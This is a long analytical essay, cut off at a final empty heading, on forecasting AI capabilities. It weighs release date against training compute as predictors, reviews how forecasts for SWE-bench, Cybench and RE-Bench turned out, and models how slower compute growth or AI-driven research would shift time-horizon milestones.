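In an invented example, the best model of 2022 used 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 100 points on a general scale. The best model of 2024 used 10²⁵ FLOP and scored 120, and the best model of 2026 used 10²⁶ FLOP and scored 140. Each row of the table gives a formula that matches all three models exactly. The last three columns show its predictions for other models.

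| Points per year | Points per tenfold increase in compute | 2028 model, 10²⁷ FLOP | 2028 model, 10²⁶ FLOP | 2026 model, 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 160 | 160 | 140 |
| 0 | 20 | 160 | 140 | 120 |
| 5 | 10 | 160 | 150 | 130 |

As long as compute keeps growing tenfold every two years, the three formulas make the same predictions, so the choice of axis doesn't matter. If the best model of 2028 uses no more compute than the best model of 2026, their predictions span 20 points. Scores from frontier models alone can't show which formula is right until compute departs from this trend.

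Smaller models can show sooner how much of the gain comes from compute and how much from other changes over time. Developers often release a small model alongside their best one, and since both have the same date, the date can't explain the gap between their scores. If the small model of 2026 scores 130, a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, and everything else that changes with time adds 5 points a year. Pimpale and colleagues have such cases in their data, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. The comparison works best when the developer has post-trained every size in the same way, as in the persuasion experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. It fails if the developer distilled the small model from the large one.

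In real data the correlation between date and log compute is high but not perfect, so a fit on both will produce an answer. The answer is imprecise, though. If the correlation is r, the standard error of each effect is larger than it would be with unrelated variables by a factor of

1 / √(1 − r²)

At a correlation of 0.95 this factor is 3.2, and at 0.99 it is 7.1. A dozen frontier models can't make up for that.

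Errors in the compute figures make matters worse, and they favour the date. Everyone knows when a model came out, while its compute is often an estimate. When two variables carry much the same information, the fit gives more credit to the one with less noise. On average, the fitted effect of compute shrinks to this fraction of the true effect:

s² · (1 − r²) / (s² · (1 − r²) + e²)

As in the section on undisclosed compute, s is the spread of the models' true compute and e is the spread of the errors in the compute estimates, both in orders of magnitude. If s is 0.6, e is 0.3 and the correlation between release date and true compute is 0.95, a fit on both variables recovers only 28% of the true effect of compute and attributes the rest to date. A fit on compute alone would recover 80%. Date may therefore appear to matter more than compute in a regression only because the dates are more accurate.

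### Moore's law and Wright's law

Researchers who study the cost of manufactured goods met the same problem decades ago. Moore's law began with Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, who formulated it in 1965, as MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology* recounts. In its general form it makes the cost of a technology fall exponentially with time. Theodore Wright had proposed in 1936, from the cost of aeroplanes, that cost falls as a power of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. With t for time and x for cumulative production, the two laws are

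Moore: cost = B · e^(−m·t)

Wright: cost = A · x^(−w)

People usually interpret Wright's law as a law of learning, in which a company gets better at making a product as it makes more of it. Moore's law includes no such cause. Under Moore's law, cost falls at the same rate regardless of what anyone does.

In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two laws coincide when production grows exponentially. Substituting x = C · e^(g·t) into Wright's law gives a cost proportional to e^(−w·g·t), which is Moore's law with m = w · g.

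For example, suppose cost falls by 20% with every doubling of cumulative production, and production doubles every two years. Cost then falls by about 10.6% a year, and a chart against time fits as well as a chart against production. If production then slows to a doubling every four years, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall to 57% of its starting value over the next decade, while Moore's law still predicts 33%.

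*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both laws and four others on 62 technologies, including transistors, beer, aluminium and solar panels. Each technology had 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production data. The researchers picked a past year, fitted each law to earlier data, forecast the costs of later years, and measured the errors. They repeated this for every possible starting year.

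Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The difference was clearest at long range, but it was only on the edge of statistical significance. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so Sahal's condition held. When Nagy and colleagues compared each technology's measured w with m / g, the two values were close.

One of the other laws, proposed by William Nordhaus, combined time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but made large and erratic errors on later years, so the researchers dropped it from their main comparison. Collinearity would lead us to expect this, because many different weightings of the two variables fit the past equally well, and a weighting that happens to fit the noise can produce forecasts that are badly wrong. A forecaster who puts date and compute into one regression runs the same risk with far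 less data.

The parallel with AI is loose, because a model's training compute is the input to one product and not a running total. But a compute axis, like Wright's law and unlike a date axis or Moore's law, ties progress to something developers can stop doing. Wright's law also needs a separate forecast of production to predict a future year's cost, just as a fit on compute needs a separate forecast of compute. The 62 technologies could not show which law holds when growth stops, because their production seldom fell much. Nagy and colleagues say that examples of falling production would have allowed a better test of one of the other laws, which is based on annual output.

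### Six methods and 38 models

Before making their forecasts for agents, Pimpale and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the axes for AI. They used 38 models that had both an entry on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena. Each model had scores on six benchmarks. Five covered instruction following, hard reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, and reasoning about stories, and the sixth was a difficult general exam.

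They compared six ways of predicting a benchmark score. Two fit the score directly against release date or scaled compute. The other four first use either input to predict Elo or PC-1, then use that to predict the score.

Pimpale and colleagues used an expanding-window test to imitate real forecasting. They sorted the models by release date and split them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the oldest group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the oldest two and tested it on the third, and finally fitted it to the oldest three and tested it on the newest. No method was fitted to a model released later than those it had to predict.

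They measured the error by squaring each miss, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives large misses more weight. An error of 0.10 means the predictions typically missed by about 10 percentage points.

Before testing the complete methods, they checked how well each of the four quantities alone predicts a benchmark score across all the models, including the weak ones. When they tested PC-1, they left the target benchmark out of its calculation, so that the score being predicted was not one of its inputs.

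| Quantity used to predict the benchmark score | Average error, all models |
|---|---|
| PC-1 | 0.068 |
| Elo rating | 0.080 |
| Scaled compute (logarithm) | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

Compute was clearly a better predictor than release date here, and both general scores predicted better than compute. The general scores had an advantage because they come from tests of the same model whose score they predict. A forecaster has no such tests for a model that doesn't exist yet.

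The test of the complete methods counted errors only for frontier models.

| Step in between | Starting from scaled compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The two best methods both start from the release date. Pimpale and colleagues conclude that date outperforms compute overall as an input.

### Why compute wins one test and loses the other

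The two results don't contradict each other because they concern different sets of models. Among all 38 models, many came out at about the same time and differed greatly in size. Suppose a developer releases two models of different sizes on the same day, and they score 30% and 50%. A curve fitted to release dates has to predict the same score for both, so at best it predicts 40% and misses each by 10 points. A curve fitted to compute can predict a different score for each. Release date therefore predicts less well when the data include more small models.

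Release date is weakest as a predictor for smaller models, which a test of the frontier excludes. The test includes only record-setting models, each newer than the last, whose developers improved their methods over time. Release date captures those improvements along with the growth in compute, while a curve over compute alone underestimates the newer models.

A dangerous capability forecast concerns the first model to cross a threshold, so the frontier test is the more relevant of the two. A regulator who wants to know whether a small open model released last month is likely to have a hazardous skill should instead look at its training compute.

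The frontier test supports release date less strongly than the two winning figures suggest. Compute does slightly better than date when the method has no middle step (0.119 against 0.125). Date wins by 0.023 when the middle step is PC-1 and by 0.102 when it is Elo, so much of its overall advantage comes from one very bad result, the 0.197 for the path from compute through Elo. I expect that a few badly predicted models partly explain why that result is so far from the others.

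The two columns may also cover different test models, because the models on the compute frontier are not all on the date frontier.

The test also favours compute because it gives compute-based methods the actual training compute of the later model whose score they predict. A forecaster would have had to guess it. At the rate Denain found on GPQA Diamond, about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a guess that was wrong by a factor of three would add an error of nearly 6 points. The table leaves out this error, so its compute column understates how far off a forecast for a particular date would be.

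### How much the errors can settle

The 38 models fall into four groups of nine or ten, and only some of the models in each group are on the frontier. Pimpale and colleagues warn that the frontier errors are therefore likely to be noisy, and they skip any group with no frontier model.

A single model can change how the methods rank. Suppose a method predicts ten frontier models and misses each by 8 points, for an error of 0.080. If it misses one of them by 20 points instead, the error rises to 0.099, an increase larger than the gap between the two best methods (0.082 and 0.095).

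The test windows are also short. Each group contains the same number of models, so groups from periods of frequent releases cover little time, in one case only about two months. At 14 points a year, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by little more than 2 points in two months. Date and compute can hardly diverge in that time, and success over two months is weak evidence that a forecast will hold two or three years ahead.

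The models and benchmarks also differ from those in a dangerous capability forecast. Open models trail the best closed ones, and the six benchmarks consist of short-answer questions, while an attack on a computer network takes many steps.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast agent performance from release date through Elo, the second-best method, because some frontier models lack the benchmark scores that PC-1 needs. The tests support that choice, but they don't show that release date would predict better than compute if every developer disclosed its training compute.

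### The forecasts for January 2026

The agent forecasts, published in February 2025, covered SWE-bench Verified (500 real software problems), Cybench (40 hacking challenges) and RE-Bench. For the first two, the researchers ran 17 models with the same simple agent software, which gave each model two command-line tools, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The low-elicitation forecast used only these runs, and the high-elicitation forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. For RE-Bench, the researchers had METR's scores for eight models and no high-elicitation data.

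Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the best published scores at the end of 2025 alongside the median forecasts that 421 survey respondents had made for that year.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation | Median of the survey | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
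| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The method's typical error in the earlier tests was 9.5 points, so the SWE-bench miss is ordinary but the Cybench miss is large. The RE-Bench forecast was 0.40 too low, on a scale where 1 is human expert performance.

The low-elicitation forecasts for SWE-bench and Cybench are for a model with simple tools and a small budget. Developers' published scores don't test these forecasts, because developers tune their agent software and report their best results. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) notes that Anthropic used its own software to run Claude Mythos Preview, and that nobody had independently verified the competitors' figures listed beside it.

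On SWE-bench, other forecasters made nearly the same mistake. The survey's median was one point above the trend forecast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* calls progress surprisingly slow. The scenario AI 2027 had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score at that point was 74.5%. On Cybench, the survey underestimated the score by even more than the trend did. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents ignored the existing trend, and that others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

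On RE-Bench, the trend's forecast was much worse than people's. The respondents knew that the best score was about 0.6 and still expected 1.1. Many of the higher forecasts were based on the belief that reasoning models would be good at these tasks, which a line through earlier models' Elo ratings could not take into account.

### The dates for 90%

The high-elicitation forecast put the date when Cybench scores would cross 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval that began in April 2026. *Cybench*, a page of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, gives scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 100% for Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026. The crossing came about ten months before the forecast date and two months before the interval began.

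Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 challenges. If Opus 4.6 had failed the other five, it would have scored 87.5% on the full set, so it very likely crossed the threshold, but this is not certain. Either way, the forecast was late, because its curve rises from 66% in January to 90% in December and would not reach 82%, a score already reached in late 2025, until July 2026.

The order of events was different on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record of 80.9% in November 2025, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February 2026 and Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April, according to *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a LessWrong discussion in which one commenter called the Mythos score a huge, discontinuous jump.

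By a rough calculation, the forecast implied that the best score would reach 90% in mid-March 2026. This assumes an S-curve passing through 62% in January 2025, about the score of the best public agent at the time, and 87% a year later. The actual crossing came about three weeks later than implied. The forecast was too high in January 2026 and nearly right in April because the real scores stayed flat for months and then jumped, while the curve rose smoothly.

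The agreement is partly luck, because Pimpale and colleagues define release as the date when the public can use a model, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. By their definition, the crossing came later. Some of the gain could also come from contaminated training data, since the problems are taken from public code. *SWE-bench*, from the same set of notes, reports that Anthropic analysed this at length and concluded that contamination does not explain the improvement.

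For RE-Bench, the interval for reaching expert level, a score of 1, ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that level by November 2025, near the early end. However, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) judged the model's overall result on the benchmark to be substantially below the company's alert threshold for automated AI research. A forecaster who had treated a score of 1 as the dangerous level would have counted this as a crossing, but Google did not.

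### Axis, elicitation or inference compute

All three forecasts use the same line to predict the best Elo rating from the date. If that line had been too shallow, it would have pulled all three forecasts down. The SWE-bench forecast was too high, so an error in the date trend can't explain the whole pattern. At least some of the error came from converting Elo ratings into benchmark scores or from differences in how people ran the tests.

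Elicitation can easily produce misses of this size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple agent software, while the best public agent built on the same model solved 62.2%. The model's release date and training compute were the same in both cases. The low-elicitation forecast put the best model of January 2026 at 54%, below what better software had already achieved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year earlier.

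The gap between the low and high forecasts was 33 points for SWE-bench but only 11 for Cybench, which suggests why the Cybench forecast in particular went wrong. By early 2025 many teams had competed to build good agents for SWE-bench, but apparently few had done so for Cybench. The "high" forecast for Cybench was therefore probably not very high, and later developers had more room to improve on it. This would explain why the forecasts underestimated scores on Cybench but not on SWE-bench, although better training in hacking could have produced the same scores.

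Pimpale and colleagues warned that their method ignored the inference compute used by new reasoning models and might be too conservative. That explanation fits the RE-Bench result best. Google DeepMind let Gemini 3 Pro attempt each task 16 times, for two hours each time, and counted the best attempt on most tasks. It also left out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access. Pimpale and colleagues did not know in detail how METR had run the earlier models, so nobody can say how much of the rise from 0.6 to 1.13 came from the test conditions.

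Inference compute explains the Cybench miss less well, because the scores did not depend on picking the best of many tries or on the setting that uses the most compute. The Cybench figures are the success rate of a single attempt. According to Section 3 of the notes, Anthropic ran its cyber tests of Mythos Preview with extended thinking off and effort at the default setting, though the model could still reason between steps with a separate tool.

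A model's effort setting can change its SWE-bench Verified score by a few points. TechInformed reports that Claude Opus 4.5 matched its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at medium effort and beat it by 4.3 points at high effort. A forecast error of 6 points is not much larger than this difference between two settings of one model.

Nobody can rerun the forecasts with compute on the axis, because the developers of the top-scoring models keep their compute secret. A forecaster in February 2025 who assumed that the best models' compute would grow fivefold within a year might have got results close to the date-based forecasts. One who knew that GPT-5 would use less compute than GPT-4.5 would probably have predicted lower scores and missed by more on Cybench and RE-Bench.

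Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws they compared. The agent forecasts have a similar pattern. The same method, used on the same date with the same axis, missed by 6 points on software and by 16 points in the opposite direction on hacking, while the two best methods in the earlier tests differed by 1.3 points. A forecaster with limited time would probably improve the forecast of the crossing date more by checking how the past scores were obtained than by changing the axis.

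## Whether a date trend assumes that investment keeps growing

AI companies have paid for much of their progress with fast-growing spending on chips. A line over release dates contains no spending figures, but a forecaster who extends it may be relying on that growth anyway. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model's capability depends on inputs, such as training compute and better methods, and not on the calendar.
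2. Over the years that the forecaster fits, those inputs grew at steady rates.
3. The slope of the line is therefore a sum. Each input contributes its growth rate multiplied by its return, meaning how much capability rises when that input grows.
4. Extending the line assumes that this sum stays the same.

On this argument, the date trend could continue even if spending slowed, as long as another input sped up enough to compensate. The forecaster needs to know how much of the trend's slope comes from compute, and whether the other inputs would keep growing without it.

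### How compute and methods add up

Few people dispute that capability depends on inputs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that a 1% increase in training compute, with methods unchanged, lengthens METR's time horizon by about 0.45%, so a tenfold increase lengthens it about 2.8-fold. It also estimates that better methods, including post-training, have the same effect each year as multiplying compute by about 3.5.

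Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods multiply that by 3.5. Effective compute then grows 14-fold a year, and the horizon grows by 14^0.454, or 3.3-fold. It therefore doubles every seven months, which is the long-run trend that Kwa and colleagues first reported. The match isn't independent evidence, because Whitfill and colleagues calculated the 3.5 from the horizon trend. With these figures, compute accounts for a little over half of the trend's slope on a logarithmic scale, and methods account for the rest.

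### The total grew steadily, but the parts did not

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They counted experiments and training runs but not the compute that serves customers. Converting dollars into FLOP took some guesswork about chips, prices and utilisation. The estimates form a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale.

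The pre-training compute of the best models hardly grew for more than two years after GPT-4, while the compute used for reinforcement learning grew very quickly from a tiny base. A trend over dates can stay smooth while one input takes over from another, so a forecaster who sees a straight line over seven years can't assume that the same input will sustain it for the next three.

Most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and testimony from its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times as much. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Tripling the budget and getting 30% more compute per dollar gives 3.9 times the compute, close to the fourfold yearly growth in OpenAI's computing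 power. With a constant budget, better chips would give 1.3 times the compute.

### A model in which compute also drives methods

Whitfill and colleagues asked what would happen to METR's trend if compute grew more slowly. They started from two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is accumulated algorithmic progress, so A · C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how fast methods improve, where E is the compute researchers use for experiments. The constant λ sets how much extra experimental compute speeds up discovery, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as methods improve.

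The rest follows in four steps:

1. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of methods, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β.
2. When E grows steadily, this rate settles at a constant value. It can only be constant if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so methods grow at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the settling takes a matter of months.
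3. If a company increases experimental and training compute at the same rate g, effective compute grows at (1 + λ/β) · g.
4. Multiplying by γ, the return of 0.45 from above, gives the growth rate of the horizon:

growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving one means, for example, going from fourfold growth a year to twofold. The horizon and OpenAI's compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ was constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the horizon, so the horizon's doubling time goes from 7 months to 14.

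The forecaster doesn't need to know γ, λ or β separately:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

A compute slowdown has such a large effect in this model because it slows progress in two ways. Companies train smaller models than they otherwise would, and their researchers can run fewer experiments, so methods improve more slowly.

### The test on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

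If γ is constant and methods stay the same, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Better methods should shift the line upwards without changing its slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes trained in the same way. They measured the Llama horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores.

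A single slope, fitted to all 30 data points with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, explained 91% of the variation that the starting levels left over. The points levelled off somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the small models had far more data for their size than the large one. Replacing raw compute with scaled compute, which corrects for this difference, raised the figure to 95%.

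A common slope over about four orders of magnitude supports a constant γ well, but it comes from only two families, neither at the frontier. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive, because some levelling off remained. When they allowed the return to compute to fall as compute grows, the fit improved slightly, to 97%.

The test also leaves out the more contestable half of the model. Methods are the same within a family, so comparing sizes of Llama can't show whether methods would improve more slowly if compute grew more slowly. If methods kept improving at 3.5× a year regardless, slowing compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year would leave the horizon growing at 74% of its old pace instead of 50%.

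### Month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's forecast of its spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that FLOP per dollar would keep rising at its 2018–2025 rate. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028, and then its growth slows.

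The model then predicts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple trend over dates. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. For a one-week horizon at 50% reliability, it is only two years.

A slowdown delays more demanding milestones by more, because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after it begins. In an invented example, the best model in October 2026 has a horizon of 2 hours at 50% reliability and 24 minutes at 80%. Both horizons double every 8 months until October 2028 and every 16 months after that.

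| Threshold | Crossing without the slowdown | Crossing with the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours at 50% | June 2029 | February 2030 | 8 months |
| 167 hours at 50% | January 2031 | April 2033 | 27 months |
| 167 hours at 80% | July 2032 | May 2036 | 46 months |

The delay also depends on whether the return to compute stays constant. When Whitfill and colleagues reran the forecast with a falling return, which fitted Llama and Qwen slightly better, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. They treat their main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish. The gap between the two figures comes from a small curve in a few dozen data points, so it is better evidence of the forecast's uncertainty than of which figure is right.

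### OpenAI's plans have grown since

OpenAI has raised its compute plans several times since that forecast. The Information's article gave a headline figure of $350 billion. In July, Hess (2026) put the plan for the years up to 2030 at $750 billion in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the company had given investors a target of $600 billion in February and that a July presentation showed $856 billion. These figures may not all cover the same years or kinds of spending.

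A larger total doesn't necessarily mean faster growth. If OpenAI multiplied its planned spending in every year by 1.43, the ratio of $856 billion to $600 billion, the annual growth rate would stay the same and the trend line would move up without changing slope. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, horizon and compute grew at nearly the same rate, so 1.43 times the compute would lengthen the horizon by about the same factor. That is half a doubling, or three to four months of progress at the old pace. But if OpenAI puts most of the extra money into 2029 and 2030, the slowdown begins later and the crossing dates of distant thresholds move earlier by much more than a few months.

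OpenAI's reported finances suggest that growth may slow before 2028. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing a report by The Information, says the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, while its revenue triples to $105 billion. If total spending roughly equals revenue plus cash burn, it rises from about $80 billion to $145 billion, or 1.8-fold. With chips 30% more cost-effective, the company could buy about 2.4 times as much compute, well short of fourfold. This calculation is rough because not all the money goes to compute, and the share that does could rise.

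### What happens if compute growth halves

Suppose that training compute, which has grown fivefold a year, grows only 2.24-fold (the square root of five) a year from now on. Its growth rate is then half the old one on a logarithmic scale. The effect on capability depends on how fast methods improve and whether they slow down too. If methods keep improving threefold a year, growth in effective compute falls from 15-fold to 6.7-fold (3 × 2.24) a year. On a logarithmic scale, the new pace is ln 6.7 / ln 15, or 70% of the old one.

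The table repeats the calculation for other rates of algorithmic progress. The last column applies it to the example from the first section, in which the best model has a 2-hour horizon and the unbroken trend crosses the 32-hour threshold in June 2029.

| Methods | Effective compute, before | Effective compute, after | Pace after the slowdown | 32-hour crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep improving 3× a year | 15× a year | 6.7× a year | 70% | July 2030 |
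| Keep improving 6× a year | 30× a year | 13× a year | 76% | March 2030 |
| Keep improving 16× a year | 80× a year | 36× a year | 82% | January 2030 |
| Slow in step with compute | any | its square root | 50% | February 2032 |

The 3× and 6× rows are better for estimating a first crossing, because 16× is a catch-up rate. But the largest difference is between methods that keep their pace and methods that don't. The crossing moves by 19 months between the first and last rows, compared with six months between 3× and 16×.

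There are good reasons to expect progress in methods to slow at least somewhat if investment stops growing. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest past improvements were worth more at larger scale, so part of the measured progress would fade if training runs stopped growing. Both reasons support the last row. An independent source of progress, such as more or better researchers, would have the opposite effect.

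A forecaster who extends the date trend while expecting compute growth to halve is implicitly predicting that methods will improve 2.24 times as much each year as they do now. That means 6.7× a year instead of 3×, or 13× instead of 6×.

### Whether AI researchers could make up the difference

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not the number or skill of researchers, limits how fast methods improve. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without additional compute. They acknowledge that the model applies only while compute remains the bottleneck.

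They also checked what happens if researchers matter too. In this version, with growth rates on a logarithmic scale,

growth of methods = 0.95 × (0.33 × growth of experimental compute + 0.67 × growth of research labour)

The constants are estimates for OpenAI from earlier work by Anson Ho and Whitfill. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute. With these figures, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so hiring at the current rate offsets very little of a slowdown.

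AI researchers could change this result, because their number isn't tied to hiring. The same equation gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and their output grows in proportion both to the quality of the software and to the compute that runs them. Growth in research labour then equals growth in methods plus growth in compute. Solving for the growth of methods gives

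growth of methods = 0.95 × growth of compute ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.67)

which is about 2.6 times the growth of compute.

| Who does the research | Growth of compute | Growth of methods | Growth of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff growing 1.6× a year | 5× a year | 2.2× a year | 11× a year |
| Staff growing 1.6× a year | 2.24× a year | 1.7× a year | 3.9× a year |
| AI systems | 2.24× a year | 8.2× a year | 18× a year |

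On these assumptions, AI researchers would more than make up for the halving of compute growth, and the date trend would become steeper. But the last row is optimistic because it assumes that AI can replace every human researcher and that software twice as good does twice as much research. It also gives the rate that progress would eventually settle at, which could take years to reach.

Even in that row, progress depends on compute. The product 0.95 × 0.67 is 0.64, and a software-only singularity would require a product above 1. Below 1, each improvement in software leads to a smaller one, so if compute stopped growing, progress in methods would gradually fade. Replacing 0.95 with an estimate of 1.5 or more would reverse this conclusion, and the evidence for 0.95 comes from a single company.

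Running AI researchers also uses compute that a company could have used for experiments. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day, or more than $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. If chips are scarce, a company has to choose between running more AI researchers and running more experiments.

### How long compute growth can last

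Two analyses by Epoch AI suggest that growth in compute will slow within a few years. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) concerns the time between planning a project and seeing whether it pays. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands within about half a year. A data centre costing several billion dollars takes one or two years. Epoch AI thinks investments of around $300 billion would require a new chip factory, which takes four to five years.

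Investors who are unsure of the returns want to see results from one stage before they pay for the next, so the stages come further apart if each one takes longer. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time a stage takes. On that basis, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of 2030 as the existing trend implied.

So far OpenAI has not followed this path. Its spending on compute was growing 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the estimate, and it roughly tripled in 2026. This doesn't refute the argument, because the largest projects are only now reaching the sizes at which Epoch AI expects long delays. Epoch AI also acknowledged that companies can sometimes build much faster than usual. For example, xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

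Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of all operating AI compute at 15–20% at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been quadrupling each year while the world's total tripled. A company can grow faster than the total only by taking a larger share of it. If the two companies start at 20% and keep quadrupling their compute each year while the total triples, their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five.

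Once AI developers can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply. If that supply kept tripling each year, their compute growth would fall from fourfold to threefold a year, which is 79% of the old rate on a logarithmic scale. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, a 7-month doubling time would then lengthen to about 9 months.

The world's supply of AI compute may not keep tripling either. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. It estimates that the industry would have to more than double that spending every year to keep compute growing fourfold annually. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled every year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, almost 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

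AI compute would keep growing even if spending on it stopped growing. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has tripled in the past year, and the industry then spends the same amount every year while chips become 30% more cost-effective annually. Ignoring chips that wear out, the stock still grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. The date trend would slow gradually over several years, so the change would be hard to spot at first.

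A company can also enlarge its training runs without a bigger budget by giving them a larger share of its compute. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that a lab could keep increasing its largest runs fivefold for another year or two this way. Suppose final training runs take 10% of research compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in one of their checks, and a company raises this to 50%. Training compute grows fivefold, but experimental compute falls from 90% to 50% of the total. In their model, this eventually leaves methods at about 57% of the level they would otherwise have reached. The net gain is 2.9-fold, and the company can make this change only once.

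### What the speed-up since 2024 implies

METR's time horizons have grown faster in recent years without a matching increase in the growth rate of compute. Horizons grew 3.6-fold a year in the fit that starts in 2019 and 6.9-fold a year in the fit that starts in 2023, while OpenAI's computing power continued to grow about fourfold a year. The ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, measured in logarithms, was therefore 0.9 for the longer period and 1.4 for the shorter one. Whitfill and colleagues' forecasting rule requires this ratio to stay constant.

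Some forecasters attribute the change to the rapid early growth of reinforcement learning while it used little of the budget. If they are right, the fast growth will end once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the budget, and the horizon will return to growing with total compute. It would still be ahead of the old trend, however. Two years at METR's fastest doubling time of 89 days, rather than the old 196 days, would put the horizon 4.5 doublings ahead, or about 2.4 years of progress at the old pace.

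The other leading explanation is that AI has begun to speed up research, which METR judged to be the main cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration. This is the best evidence so far that research labour can steepen the trend. But Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's total compute was probably growing even faster than OpenAI's, which would have given Anthropic's AI assistants more and more compute for their experiments. METR's finding therefore doesn't show that the assistants could have kept up the pace with less compute.

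Neither explanation contradicts Epoch AI's work on the limits. The trend sped up while compute kept growing at its usual rate, so compute isn't the only thing that matters. But this doesn't show what happens when compute growth slows, because that hasn't happened yet. If reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, its effect could run out at around the same time as compute runs out of room to grow. The slope would then fall twice within a few years, first to the old trend and then below it.

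The speed-up also changes which forecasts depend on continued investment. On METR's fit since 2023, a 167-hour horizon at 50% reliability arrives in September 2027, before OpenAI's compute growth slows in Whitfill and colleagues' projection. The 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, so it reaches the same length in mid-2028, about when the slowdown would begin. On the fast trend, a slowdown in 2028 would therefore have little effect on either date. It would greatly affect the dates for thresholds of several months or a year, and for any threshold if the horizon returns to its slower pace.

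### The training pauses of 2026

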